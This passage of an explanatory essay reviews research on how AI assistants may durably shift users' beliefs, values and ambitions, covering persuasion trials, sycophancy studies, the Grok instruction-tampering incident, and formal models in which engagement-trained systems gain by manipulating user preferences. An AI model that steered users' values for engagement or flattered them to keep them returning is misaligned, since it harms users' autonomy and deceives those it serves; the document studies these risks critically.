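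It isn't known whether the remaining shift in belief is permanent, or whether shifts from repeated conversations add up. A person's tenth conversation about rent control may mostly repeat arguments they absorbed in the first. The AI in these studies was also trying to persuade people about one policy, and the shifts it caused were probably far larger than those from an ordinary conversation about someone's week.

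### Lasting changes for the better

A lasting change in belief is not necessarily harmful. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then countered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later.

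Participants also became less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't touched. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to worldview, a connected set of general beliefs and values. If a discussion of the moon landings makes someone more sceptical of a story about vaccines, something more general than one belief has probably changed. Most people would call this an improvement, and it resembles the version of Beth's story in which the assistant argued openly. The believers heard evidence that addressed their own reasons, and presumably few would feel manipulated if they reread the conversation.

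It is unclear why this effect held for two months while political attitudes drifted back within one. One possibility is that a factual claim can be settled, whereas people keep hearing both sides of a political argument, such as one about taxes. The technique can also lead people to false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them.

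Another experiment changed a general disposition directly. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) studied intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, in 400 participants. Compared with a control group, people who had reflective dialogues with an AI gained a moderate amount (0.41 standard deviations) and had lost none of it 14 days later. If the result holds up, it suggests that AI can shift more than isolated opinions. This lasting change might make people more resistant to harmful influence, or possibly just easier to influence.

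People whose beliefs become more accurate don't always get better at judging information. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true or false before, during and after help from an AI. The AI corrected their mistakes while it was available. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged without the AI later in the same session, fell over the four weeks by about 7.7 percentage points at each step. Their accuracy before the AI's help also fell, though more slowly. Participants apparently kept the AI's corrections without learning how to make such corrections themselves. The paper attributes at least part of the decline to short-term dependence or tiredness, so it isn't clear that anyone became a worse judge of information in general.

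### One's own words, and welcome agreement

Unlike the AIs in the experiments so far, which put arguments or questions to people, a writing assistant offers words that the person then uses. Rahman and colleagues summarise experiments in which people wrote about a public debate with an assistant set to favour one side. Both their text and the attitudes they reported afterwards tended to favour that side. Most of them didn't notice the influence, and warnings didn't reduce it. The same suggestions had less effect when presented as static text. Teng and colleagues cite *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), in which the shift occurred even though users were explicitly warned of the bias.

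One explanation is that people infer what they think partly from what they do, as Owen may have done when he told his friend that he wasn't practical. After writing three paragraphs in favour of something, they conclude that they must support it.

Rahman and colleagues found traces of such borrowing even with assistants that weren't promoting a side. They compared each person's written advice with two conversations about the same dilemma with the same model, the person's own and somebody else's. Word overlap was about 5 to 7 percentage points higher with the person's own conversation. This doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed, but it suggests that someone who drafts most of their messages with an assistant could be influenced in this way many times a day, and a small, fading shift would need such frequent repetition to last.

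Sycophancy could also affect how long a change lasts, even if it doesn't lead anyone to a new view. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering advice came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to seek it again.

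Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, studied agreement without flattery. They had 1,000 people each spend three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against a claim, such as that space exploration is worth the money. People found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it argued for their own opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no such effect.

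Both experiments measured people's reactions around the time of a single conversation, so their relevance to persistence is indirect and partly conjectural. In the opening calculation, the shift levels off at 2 points because a tenth of it fades between conversations. An assistant that warmly agreed with the person's new view might prevent some of that fading, so a view that would have faded within days could still be there a month later. If people also prefer assistants that agree with them, they are likely to return to the one that reinforces the view.

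### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

Only studies with repeated conversations can show whether small shifts build up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, a four-week randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day, and included 981 of them in the final analysis. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's own choice). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks, but individual averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28.

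By the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. ChatGPT may not have caused these changes, because every group used it and holidays or the season could have had the same effect. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more prone to compulsive use, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so people having a bad month may have used the chatbot more.

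The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to them. At average levels of use, the voice conditions were associated with less loneliness and less dependence on the chatbot than text. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, which they call psychosocial outcomes. None of the four covers identity or worldview, so someone could score well on all of them after a month in which their ambitions had changed completely.

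A second paper from the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), measured whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose an AI, a human, both or neither. Over the 28 days, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those who picked their own topics, but barely changed among people who discussed non-personal matters. All three groups used ChatGPT regularly, so the time of year can't easily explain the difference.

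At the start, however, 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. That is a larger gap than random assignment would normally leave in groups of this size. One possible explanation is that different kinds of people dropped out of each group, since the 981 participants are fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preferences and still found a clear effect of topic.

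This is a preference shift, meaning a change in what people want caused by the system meant to serve them. It could matter for identity because confidants usually help shape how people see themselves. But participants only stated a preference about one kind of conversation, and the trial didn't record whom they actually confided in. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it can't show whether the preference would last through a month without the chatbot.

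Taken together, the two papers also show that people assigned personal topics became keener to talk to AI about personal matters, yet were less emotionally dependent on it than people who chose their own topics. Evidently, people can come to prefer confiding in AI without needing to. A trial that measured only dependence would have missed this change in preference, which is a reason not to treat reassuring psychosocial results as evidence that self-actualisation is unharmed.

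*Talk2AI* (2026) is better suited to tracking beliefs over time. In this dataset, each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with one of four AI models over four weeks. Persuasion was measured after every session, whereas much research on persuasion measures attitude change at a single end point. Researchers could in principle use the data to check whether the fourth conversation adds to the effect of the first three or only restores what has faded. However, the topics are narrow, and the study ran no longer than the MIT and OpenAI trial.

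### From one attitude to a worldview

Nearly all of these experiments measured opinions about matters the AI had just discussed. Over his year, Owen changed what he thought he was good at, what he wanted from work and how he described himself to friends, and each change made the others easier to believe. Many small shifts in separate attitudes might add up to a change in worldview. A worldview might also resist these shifts, because people use their general beliefs to judge new arguments, and someone whose friends, job and habits all support an outlook is reminded of it every day. The experiments don't yet show which is more likely. The spillover from one conspiracy theory to others and the policy judgements in Lyu and colleagues' second experiment suggest that changes can spread, while the rapid return of general values in Rahman and colleagues' study suggests that they often don't.

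A trial that randomly assigned people different numbers of conversations would give better evidence. In the opening calculation, 10 conversations move someone 2 points if nothing fades and 1.3 points if a tenth fades each time, a difference that would be very hard to detect. After 28 conversations the figures are 5.6 and 1.9, and after 50 they are 10 and 2. A month of daily use might therefore be long enough to distinguish the two patterns. The trial with 981 people could have begun to do so if it had asked participants about their values and aims each week.

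Such a trial would also need questions about subjects that never came up in the conversations, because a change in worldview should affect those answers too. Values and plans also change without AI, so one comparison group would have to talk to an even-handed assistant and another to none at all. The researchers would need to ask again six months or a year after the conversations ended, and to record what people did, such as the courses they applied for, as well as what they said. Finally, they could show participants what the assistant had been doing and ask whether they still stood by their new views. Without this last step, the researchers could find out whether an assistant had a lasting effect on people's outlook, but not whether it had left them worse off.

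A trial like this raises an ethical problem, because assigning people to spend a year with an assistant that quietly steers their ambitions would harm them if the worry is justified. Researchers could instead randomly assign some heavy users to go without an assistant for several months, or to use one with more balanced suggestions, and see whether their aims and descriptions of themselves drifted back. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the assistant might never have changed anything or the change might be permanent.

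## Why would an AI steer people's values, by design or by accident?

An ethics committee might stop researchers from quietly steering people's ambitions for a year, but companies and governments usually don't have to answer to one. They may have reasons to steer people, and a company may also build a system that does it without anyone planning it.

### Steering on purpose

The best-documented motive is commercial. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that developers already optimise AI systems for engagement and purchases, as well as for educational results and emotional well-being. Two papers they cite describe systems trained to increase engagement, an aim that did not require users to hold any particular view. In one, a very large short-video service trained its recommender system, the software that chooses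 what each user sees, to bring people back to the app. In the other, Chai Research trained chatbots to keep real users talking for longer.

Some governments and firms have also shaped the views that AI systems express. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the principles they want their models to follow. These principles also reflect a deliberate choice of values, though their stated purpose is to govern the model's behaviour, not the user's.

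These cases document rules and outputs, but they don't show that anyone's values changed. Lyu and colleagues' experiment makes such a change plausible, because two chatbots programmed with opposing moral theories made participants' reasoning diverge.

More ambitious steering is still hypothetical. A government might give every pupil a free tutor that treats the ruling party's version of history as common sense, or a movement might offer its members an assistant whose career advice always steers them towards the movement. Neither would need much technical skill. Carroll and colleagues note that designers can reward a system for the influence they want, and that stopping a system from influencing people as a side effect is much harder.

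A firm's incentive to steer people's values would depend more on its AI's reach than on the AI's skill at persuasion. *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* borrows the term "performative power" from work published in 2022, where it measures how far a firm can change a population by running an algorithm. A firm with more of this power can gain more by steering people towards behaviour that profits it. A firm with an AI tutor in every school would have far more of it than a firm with one of fifty competing apps.

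### Steering that nobody planned

A system can also steer people because of how its developers score it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users' preferences. This incentive comes from training, which tries out different ways of choosing content and strengthens the ones that bring more engagement. If changing people's interests increases engagement, training will tend to favour that, whether or not anyone at the company has thought of it.

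Suppose Owen's assistant earns one unit for each hour he spends talking to it. While he has varied interests, he talks for 5 hours a week. If he cared about little except his office career, he would talk for 8. To narrow his interests, the assistant would have to spend a week steering him away from woodwork, which would irritate him so much that he talked for only 1 hour. Over *n* weeks, the totals are:

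without steering: 5*n*

with steering: 1 + 8(*n* − 1)

Over one week, steering Owen produces 1 unit and leaving him alone produces 5. Steering is still slightly behind after two weeks, at 9 units to 10, but it is ahead after three, at 17 to 15, and after ten, at 73 to 50. Training will therefore favour leaving Owen alone if the company scores each week separately, and narrowing his interests if it scores ten weeks together.

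The numbers are invented, and the result depends on Owen staying. If the narrower Owen got bored and left after seven weeks, steering would earn 49 units, compared with 50 without it, so a ten-week score would favour not steering. The model also has to come across the strategy during training. Training that only measures results three weeks ahead can't detect the benefit of an influence that takes ten weeks to work.

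A recommender can also succeed more often by making its users more predictable. If Owen always opens articles about pensions, recommending one almost always works. The slides for an earlier paper by Ashton and Franklin (2022), *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, trace their work to a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that such an algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its reward. Researchers have demonstrated this effect in simulations. Simulated users change as programmers specify, however, so these results show that the incentive can exist but not how often real systems act on it.

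It might seem that the mistake is to reward hours when the company should reward satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues show that the problem goes deeper. The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions has a state of the world *s*, an action *a* and a fixed reward for each step. They add *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step now depends on *θ*, and the AI's actions can change *θ*. An AI that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment therefore maximises the sum, over all steps *t*, of

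*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁; *θ*ₜ)

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so an AI that maximises the total score would convert him if it had at least three steps. Bob would be genuinely satisfied at the end, although his earlier self would have been appalled.

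Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two possible outlooks and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, changing them is the best policy over a long enough period. Owen's 8 and 5 meet this condition.

The mathematics does not determine whether the change is bad. The same numbers could describe an influence on Bob that most people would welcome, like that of a teacher who lends a pupil the right novel.

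### Looking only at the present

Short horizons seem better in the engagement example, since optimising for the one-week score left Owen alone. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue almost the opposite in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, saying that what people approve of in the moment is an unreliable guide to what will be good for them over time. Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare individual replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Denton and colleagues call this narrow attention to immediate preferences "alignment myopia", and they apply their argument to thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency.

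Exploring identity privately with a chatbot has real immediate value, and a teenager who does so would probably rate the conversation highly. But Denton and colleagues warn that a person who keeps replacing introspection with an AI's guidance may gradually stop trusting their own intuition and stop feeling that they direct their own life. They also describe workers who hand the central part of a task to AI and no longer feel that the result is theirs, whereas people who keep control of the main ideas may preserve that feeling. Someone rating a single reply can't report these effects because they would only appear later.

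*Alignment Myopia* collects findings from other studies and doesn't test whether training on short-term approval causes these losses. Denton and colleagues say such training is not the only cause. They also give thin support for their claim that sustained use can draw people's self-concept towards a chatbot's personality, citing an experiment by Li and colleagues in which conversations averaged nine minutes. Denton and colleagues' point about what the ratings leave out doesn't depend on that experiment.

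Scoring systems over longer periods, the obvious remedy, can reward harm that short-term scores miss. Denton and colleagues describe how recommender systems made this change. Early systems optimised for clicks, views and likes. When platforms saw that these often diverged from users' longer-term interests, they turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept coming back. In Owen's case, replacing the one-week score with the ten-week score would lead training to favour narrowing his interests.

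Carroll and colleagues help to explain this tension by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It allows kinds of influence that take time, gives an influence more time to make up for an initial drop in the score, and gives any bad consequences more time to affect the score. Their example of the third effect is clickbait, which gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that optimises only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon isn't safe for chatbots either, since flattery can get a favourable rating immediately.

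A longer horizon helps when the harm eventually lowers the score. Clickbait lowers it because disappointed users click less, but Owen's loss of interest in woodwork raises it because he then talks to the assistant more. Measuring for another year would only make steering score higher. Denton and colleagues accept much of this, and say that the targets for generative AI must not be reduced to engagement or continued use. They want developers to look for harm over a longer period, which is dangerous only if developers keep the old measure of success.

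### What the objective has to count

To avoid both problems, an objective must cover enough time for the harm to appear and count the harm separately from engagement and approval. It also matters whether the penalty for harm applies once or every week. In Owen's case, steering gains 3*n* − 7 units over *n* weeks. A single penalty of 30 units would outweigh the gain of 23 over ten weeks, but not the gain of 53 over twenty. A penalty of 3 units for every week he spends in the narrower state would be enough over any period, because he would never be worth more to the company than he was before.

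Someone still has to decide whether the narrower state is worse, and Owen's opinion of it depends on when they ask him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in whose evaluation of an action they use.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
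| The person's at the start | The AI may hold them to old preferences, or make their later self miserable |
| The one they would have had at each point without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that course, and may still steer them |
| The person's at each moment, with any influence on them forbidden | The AI may be able to do very little |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once remains |
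| That of one outlook the designer selects | The designer has to know which outlook is right |
| That of every outlook they could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only permissible policy |

An AI that judges outcomes by the preferences a person had at the start gains nothing by changing those preferences, but it can still influence the person as a by-product of serving them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

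The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, whichever outlook they came to hold. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved by the standards of one outlook without making it worse by those of another. This would allow a tutor that a pupil would be grateful for under every outlook they might develop. It would probably stop Owen's assistant from narrowing his interests, because he would object if he still loved woodwork. But in Bob's case it allows the AI only to do nothing, since his two outlooks disagree about everything else it could do.

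Ashton and Franklin think that judging a recommender's influence requires considering users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, much like the second-order desires in Frankfurt's theory. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would welcome a recommender that taught him to like mushrooms, while one that kept him away from them would leave him with a preference he doesn't want. Ashton and Franklin therefore reject some earlier remedies that try to remove the system's influence altogether or penalise any shift that looks unnatural. One such remedy defined a natural shift as the one a user would undergo after seeing randomly selected content, a standard that has no connection with what the user hopes to become.

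People also care about how their preferences change. Owen might be content to lose interest in woodwork after a month in a workshop, but not because his AI assistant steered him towards topics that earned it more money. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about such changes "preference-change preferences", and distinguish permissible changes from outright manipulation. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system that could predict its effect on someone might ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

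They also acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. A system could first influence a person's meta-preferences, then change their preferences with their full consent. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than preferences, but don't know how easily a system could shift them. Beth's year of constant praise raised the same difficulty. It is also hard to find an untouched set of preferences to consult. Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as something people construct and update through experience, including their interactions with AI.

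An adequate objective would therefore need at least three things besides a long horizon. The first is a measure of what the person can still do and care about, and this measure must not rise with use of the product. The second is an estimate of how they would have developed without the system. The third is a record of how they themselves wish to change, from a source the system can't easily influence, such as a statement made before they started using it. All three are hard to get, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can solve the problem. They think designers will have to choose between caution, which may mean doing very little, and a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Denton and colleagues add that such judgements risk paternalism.

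### An assistant with an old picture of its user

An assistant can hold people back without any incentive to change them. It may just serve a picture of them that has gone out of date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, simulated this with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Each user's values, *V*, are a point in a space of 60 dimensions. The assistant's stored model of those values is *M*, and *E* stands for the values that would best suit the user's current circumstances, which change over time. At each step, four things move the user:

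change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*ₛ(*N* − *V*) + *w*ₗ(*E* − *V*) + a small random change

Here *N* is the average of the values of the user's neighbours in a social network. The weight *w*ₛ is the strength of this social pull, *w*ₗ is how quickly the user learns from circumstances, and *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its stored model. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", though they admit that the term is unusual, and "influence" would be clearer. The stored model follows the user at a rate *λ*:

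change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

Users whose assistants had a stronger pull fell further behind when their circumstances kept changing. For a single user whose circumstances drift at a steady speed, Tomašev and colleagues derive an eventual delay of (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*ₗ) steps, where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates. With the paper's default values (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w*ₗ = 0.05), the user ends up 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the pull. Raising *α* to 0.3 increases the delay to 80 steps, and raising *λ* to 0.3 as well returns it to 40.

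The gap between the user and the stored model is 1/*λ*, or 10 steps with the default values, regardless of *α*. A user who judges the assistant by how well it seems to know them would therefore notice nothing wrong as both fell further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that sycophancy would make it harder to escape by hiding even the 10-step gap. The delay also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. If half of what a user learns about their circumstances comes through the stored model, the same formula gives a delay of 90 steps instead of 40.

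The paper also tested sudden changes in circumstances. Users took longer to recover when the stored model's pull on them (*α*) was stronger, and longest when that model also updated slowly. In one run of 150 steps, users with a weak pull (*α* = 0.1) recovered quickly from an extreme change, while those with a strong pull (*α* = 0.5) remained badly out of step with their circumstances and kept using their assistants heavily. The paper calls this "value lock-in", but that may be too strong a term for its basic model, because a proof in an appendix shows that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. If circumstances stop changing, the stored model catches up with the user and its pull disappears. The delay is permanent only if circumstances keep changing.

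These results follow from equations that use no data on real people's values, and the steps don't correspond to days or months. The most important assumption for self-actualisation is that *E* is the right direction to move in, so that falling behind always counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that circumstances can also favour harmful values, and that an anchor to the past might then protect people. For example, an assistant that kept reminding Owen how much he had wanted in January to make furniture might have slowed his change during the year. The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose weakens the assistant's pull whenever the user's values don't match their circumstances, so it would remove that protection just when Owen needed it.

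A simplified version, which isn't in the paper, makes the difference between delaying and blocking a change easier to see. Suppose values lie on a single scale from 0 to 1 and only two pulls act on Owen. The assistant pulls him towards its stored model *M* with strength *a*, and his friends pull him towards their view *S* with strength *b*. If *M* and *S* stay fixed, he stops moving when *a*(*M* − *V*) + *b*(*S* − *V*) = 0, which gives

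*V* = (*aM* + *bS*)/(*a* + *b*)

If *M* is 0.2, *S* is 0.8, and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, Owen settles at 0.5, halfway between *M* and *S*. If *a* is 0.3 instead, he settles at 0.35 and never gets near his friends' view.

If the stored model updates by a tenth of the gap at each step, and both Owen and the model start at 0.2, the model follows him as he moves towards his friends. It holds him back less and less, and he eventually reaches 0.8. With *a* at 0.3, he takes about 100 steps to cover nine-tenths of the distance, compared with 22 steps without the assistant. The updating model delays the change but doesn't block it. A long enough delay can still harm him, for instance if a traineeship has gone by the time he wants it.

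A developer can also build in a target that doesn't change with the user. In another appendix, Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed set of developer-chosen values to the assistant's stored model, which creates a pull that never fades. Suppose two communities have no contact, and their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1. If the developer's values sit at 0 and their pull is as strong as the users' own learning, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as they would otherwise be. The equations give the same result whether the developer chose those values to promote an outlook or as a harmless compromise.

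## How can relying on AI narrow what people attempt and aspire to?

An AI assistant can narrow someone's life without pushing their values in any direction. Mina is sixteen, likes biology and has to choose her school subjects by Easter. She asks an assistant which careers would suit her, and it suggests nursing, physiotherapy, pharmacy, teaching and laboratory work. It describes them all fairly and has no stake in her choice. She picks physiotherapy that evening and stops looking. She would have loved working at a seed bank, collecting and storing the seeds of wild plants, but she never hears that such work exists. Any loss consists of things that didn't happen, so her chat log wouldn't show it.

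### What a person can picture

*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (Fazelpour and Magnani, 2025) offers a way to describe this kind of loss. In psychology, an affordance is something that an environment allows a particular creature to do. For example, a flight of stairs affords climbing to most adults, but not to someone in a wheelchair. The paper extends the idea to imagination, using the term "aspirational affordance" for the ways in which a culture's concepts, images and stories help or hinder people in forming aspirations.

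Much of this influence comes from which possibilities people see. Mina could imagine thousands of futures, but she will seriously consider only a few. Those she has seen often come to mind more easily, and so seem more likely. She also has to notice a possibility before it can help her, and whether she acts on it depends on things like money and her family's expectations. The same list of jobs might change one girl's plans but not her neighbour's. Tests of AI systems usually examine only the outputs, so Fazelpour and Magnani want evaluators to look at the users and their circumstances too.

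They define an aspirational harm as one that occurs when AI distorts or diminishes these shared resources in ways that undermine people's ability to imagine relevant possibilities. They focus on harms that reinforce injustice and leave the rest, which would include Mina's ignorance of seed banks, to later work.

The first case is a careers system designed to avoid the usual gender bias. It encourages girls to go into science and shows them successful women scientists. But these women all followed much the same path, and all are resilient people who thrive in male-dominated workplaces. A girl who is nothing like them might conclude that science isn't for her.

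This case helps explain why Fazelpour and Magnani want a new category of harm. Researchers already speak of representational harm, when a system demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, and allocative harm, when it distributes jobs or other opportunities unfairly. The careers system portrays women as capable and may well get more of them hired, yet it still limits the kinds of scientist a girl can picture becoming. Accurate and flattering portrayals can do this too. AI-generated stories that keep giving the caring roles to women needn't suggest that women are worth less than men, but they offer little help to anyone trying to imagine a different sort of woman.

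One could object that leaving out other kinds of women is erasure, which already counts as representational harm. Fazelpour and Magnani accept that the harms often occur together. A system that links "CEO" with men can insult women, keep them out of jobs and discourage girls at the same time. But they reply that a demeaning portrait wrongs a group even if it affects nobody's life, whereas an aspirational harm concerns what people become unable to imagine. The distinction seems sound, but it makes aspirational harm harder to demonstrate, because counting pictures can reveal a stereotype but not what viewers can no longer imagine.

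In the second case, Fazelpour and Magnani asked the image generator DALL-E for Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. It added drones, holographic tablets and eco-friendly buildings, but the girls still wore hijabs. In one version of the expanded prompt, the hijabs had interactive displays. Iranian schoolgirls had joined protests against compulsory hijab laws in 2022, so the generator added new technology but left out the social change that many of them wanted. Fazelpour and Magnani call this an informal test, not an audit, and don't diagnose the cause. The test documents a default in one system, and the claim that such images could erode hope is conjecture.

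Their third case is the most closely related to worldview. AI now writes search summaries and suggests wording for people's messages, so it helps determine which explanations of society seem normal. A company or government can bias these explanations deliberately. They can also become biased unintentionally, because training can favour typical answers over unusual ones and models learn from text in which people defend existing arrangements. Someone who keeps reading that inequality is inevitable may stop seeing themselves as someone who could do anything about it. Part of this is plausible because biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes in the experiments, but the experiments didn't measure whether people became less able to imagine alternatives.

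Novels and advertisements limited people's imaginations long before AI, but Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons for treating AI differently. First, it adapts to each person in private. Anyone can mock the ideal family in an advertisement, but nobody else sees the future that an assistant describes to Mina. Second, its influence is "ecological", meaning it changes the whole setting in which people form aspirations. Scriptwriters and advertisers use AI too, so Mina may meet its defaults in a television drama without knowing it. Third, a few companies control most of this influence. When one magazine promotes an odd ideal, other magazines offer alternatives, but a quirk in a widely used model can appear wherever people use that model.

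The argument about privacy is the weakest of these, because privacy also lets a teenager explore an identity her family would punish her for. The argument about concentration looks stronger, although it depends on the market. Fazelpour and Magnani expect openly available models to help only a little, because computing power and data remain concentrated.

### Detachment, deskilling and inertia

Even someone with many possibilities has to investigate them and choose. El-Sayed and colleagues name three ways that growing reliance on AI might affect how people do this. Cognitive detachment is growing ignorance of relevant information about one's own circumstances. Cognitive deskilling is a decline in the quality of one's thinking habits and insight. Cognitive inertia is a habitual reluctance to use those abilities at all. They attribute all three to a manipulative AI, but Mina could experience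 the same effects even though her assistant is honest.

Detachment comes first in her case. She knows what physiotherapists earn and which grades she needs, but not that her chemistry teacher used to work at a seed bank or that she herself gets restless in hospitals. She might have learned both by accident if she had spent a month asking people and visiting places.

At nineteen, Mina has to choose a specialism, and deskilling begins to matter. To choose well, she has to weigh conflicting advice and work out whether she dislikes the work or just one supervisor. She had little practice at this when she was sixteen, so she does it badly and relies on the assistant again. "Deskilling" is slightly misleading here, since she is failing to gain a skill rather than losing one.

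By twenty-four she is bored with physiotherapy. She could still find out about other work, but she has lost the habit of trying. She asks the assistant whether she should stay, and when it mentions her pension, she decides to stay. More information would have helped with the detachment, and practice would have helped with the deskilling, but neither does much for someone who no longer wants to look for other work.

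In *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, Leuenberger argues that such losses affect more than the quality of a decision. She draws on Jean-Paul Sartre and other existentialists, who held that people create their identities by choosing and can't simply discover them. On this view, letting an AI tell Mina what suits her means treating her identity as a fact to look up. Leuenberger warns that people who always let AI find their music, careers and political candidates may forget how to do it themselves.

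She also thinks that recommendations can "calcify" an identity because they fit the person as they are now. A bad choice sometimes helps someone more. Moving to a city that makes them unhappy might push them to take up a new hobby. A profile can also become self-fulfilling if a system keeps showing people what it expects them to like until they like it.

Leuenberger's claim that blindly following AI is a moral failure depends on the existentialist idea that people have a duty to create themselves. Her claim about skills holds even without that idea, because discovering an identity would take practice too. But she offers no evidence that skill at one kind of choice carries over to others. Somebody who has let software pick their music for ten years may still choose a career well. Her argument is also about handing over a choice, and someone who asks for a list of suggestions may still make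 the choice themselves.

### What happens when the help stops

The best recent evidence on skill comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through twelve fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. It was preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

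The first trial probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but those with AI could pass this check by copying. This removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second trial avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand without help. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for controls. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could be due to chance. The third trial tested reading comprehension.

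How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the problems without the AI. The 27 per cent who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less, although the groups had performed similarly on the test beforehand.

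People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the controls probably benefited from practice that the others missed by copying. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who had help also came to expect immediate answers. For aspirations, skipping problems matters more than arithmetic performance, because most ambitions begin with a period of being bad at something, but the finding on skipping is less certain. The trials also measured performance only minutes after the help ended, on tasks that have little to do with identity. They make Mina's deskilling more plausible but don't test it.

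### Relationships without friction

People also develop by dealing with others who resist them. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who likes that their partner has no family or friends to deal with: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". The paper calls such relationships frictionless and suggests two ways they might limit a person's growth.

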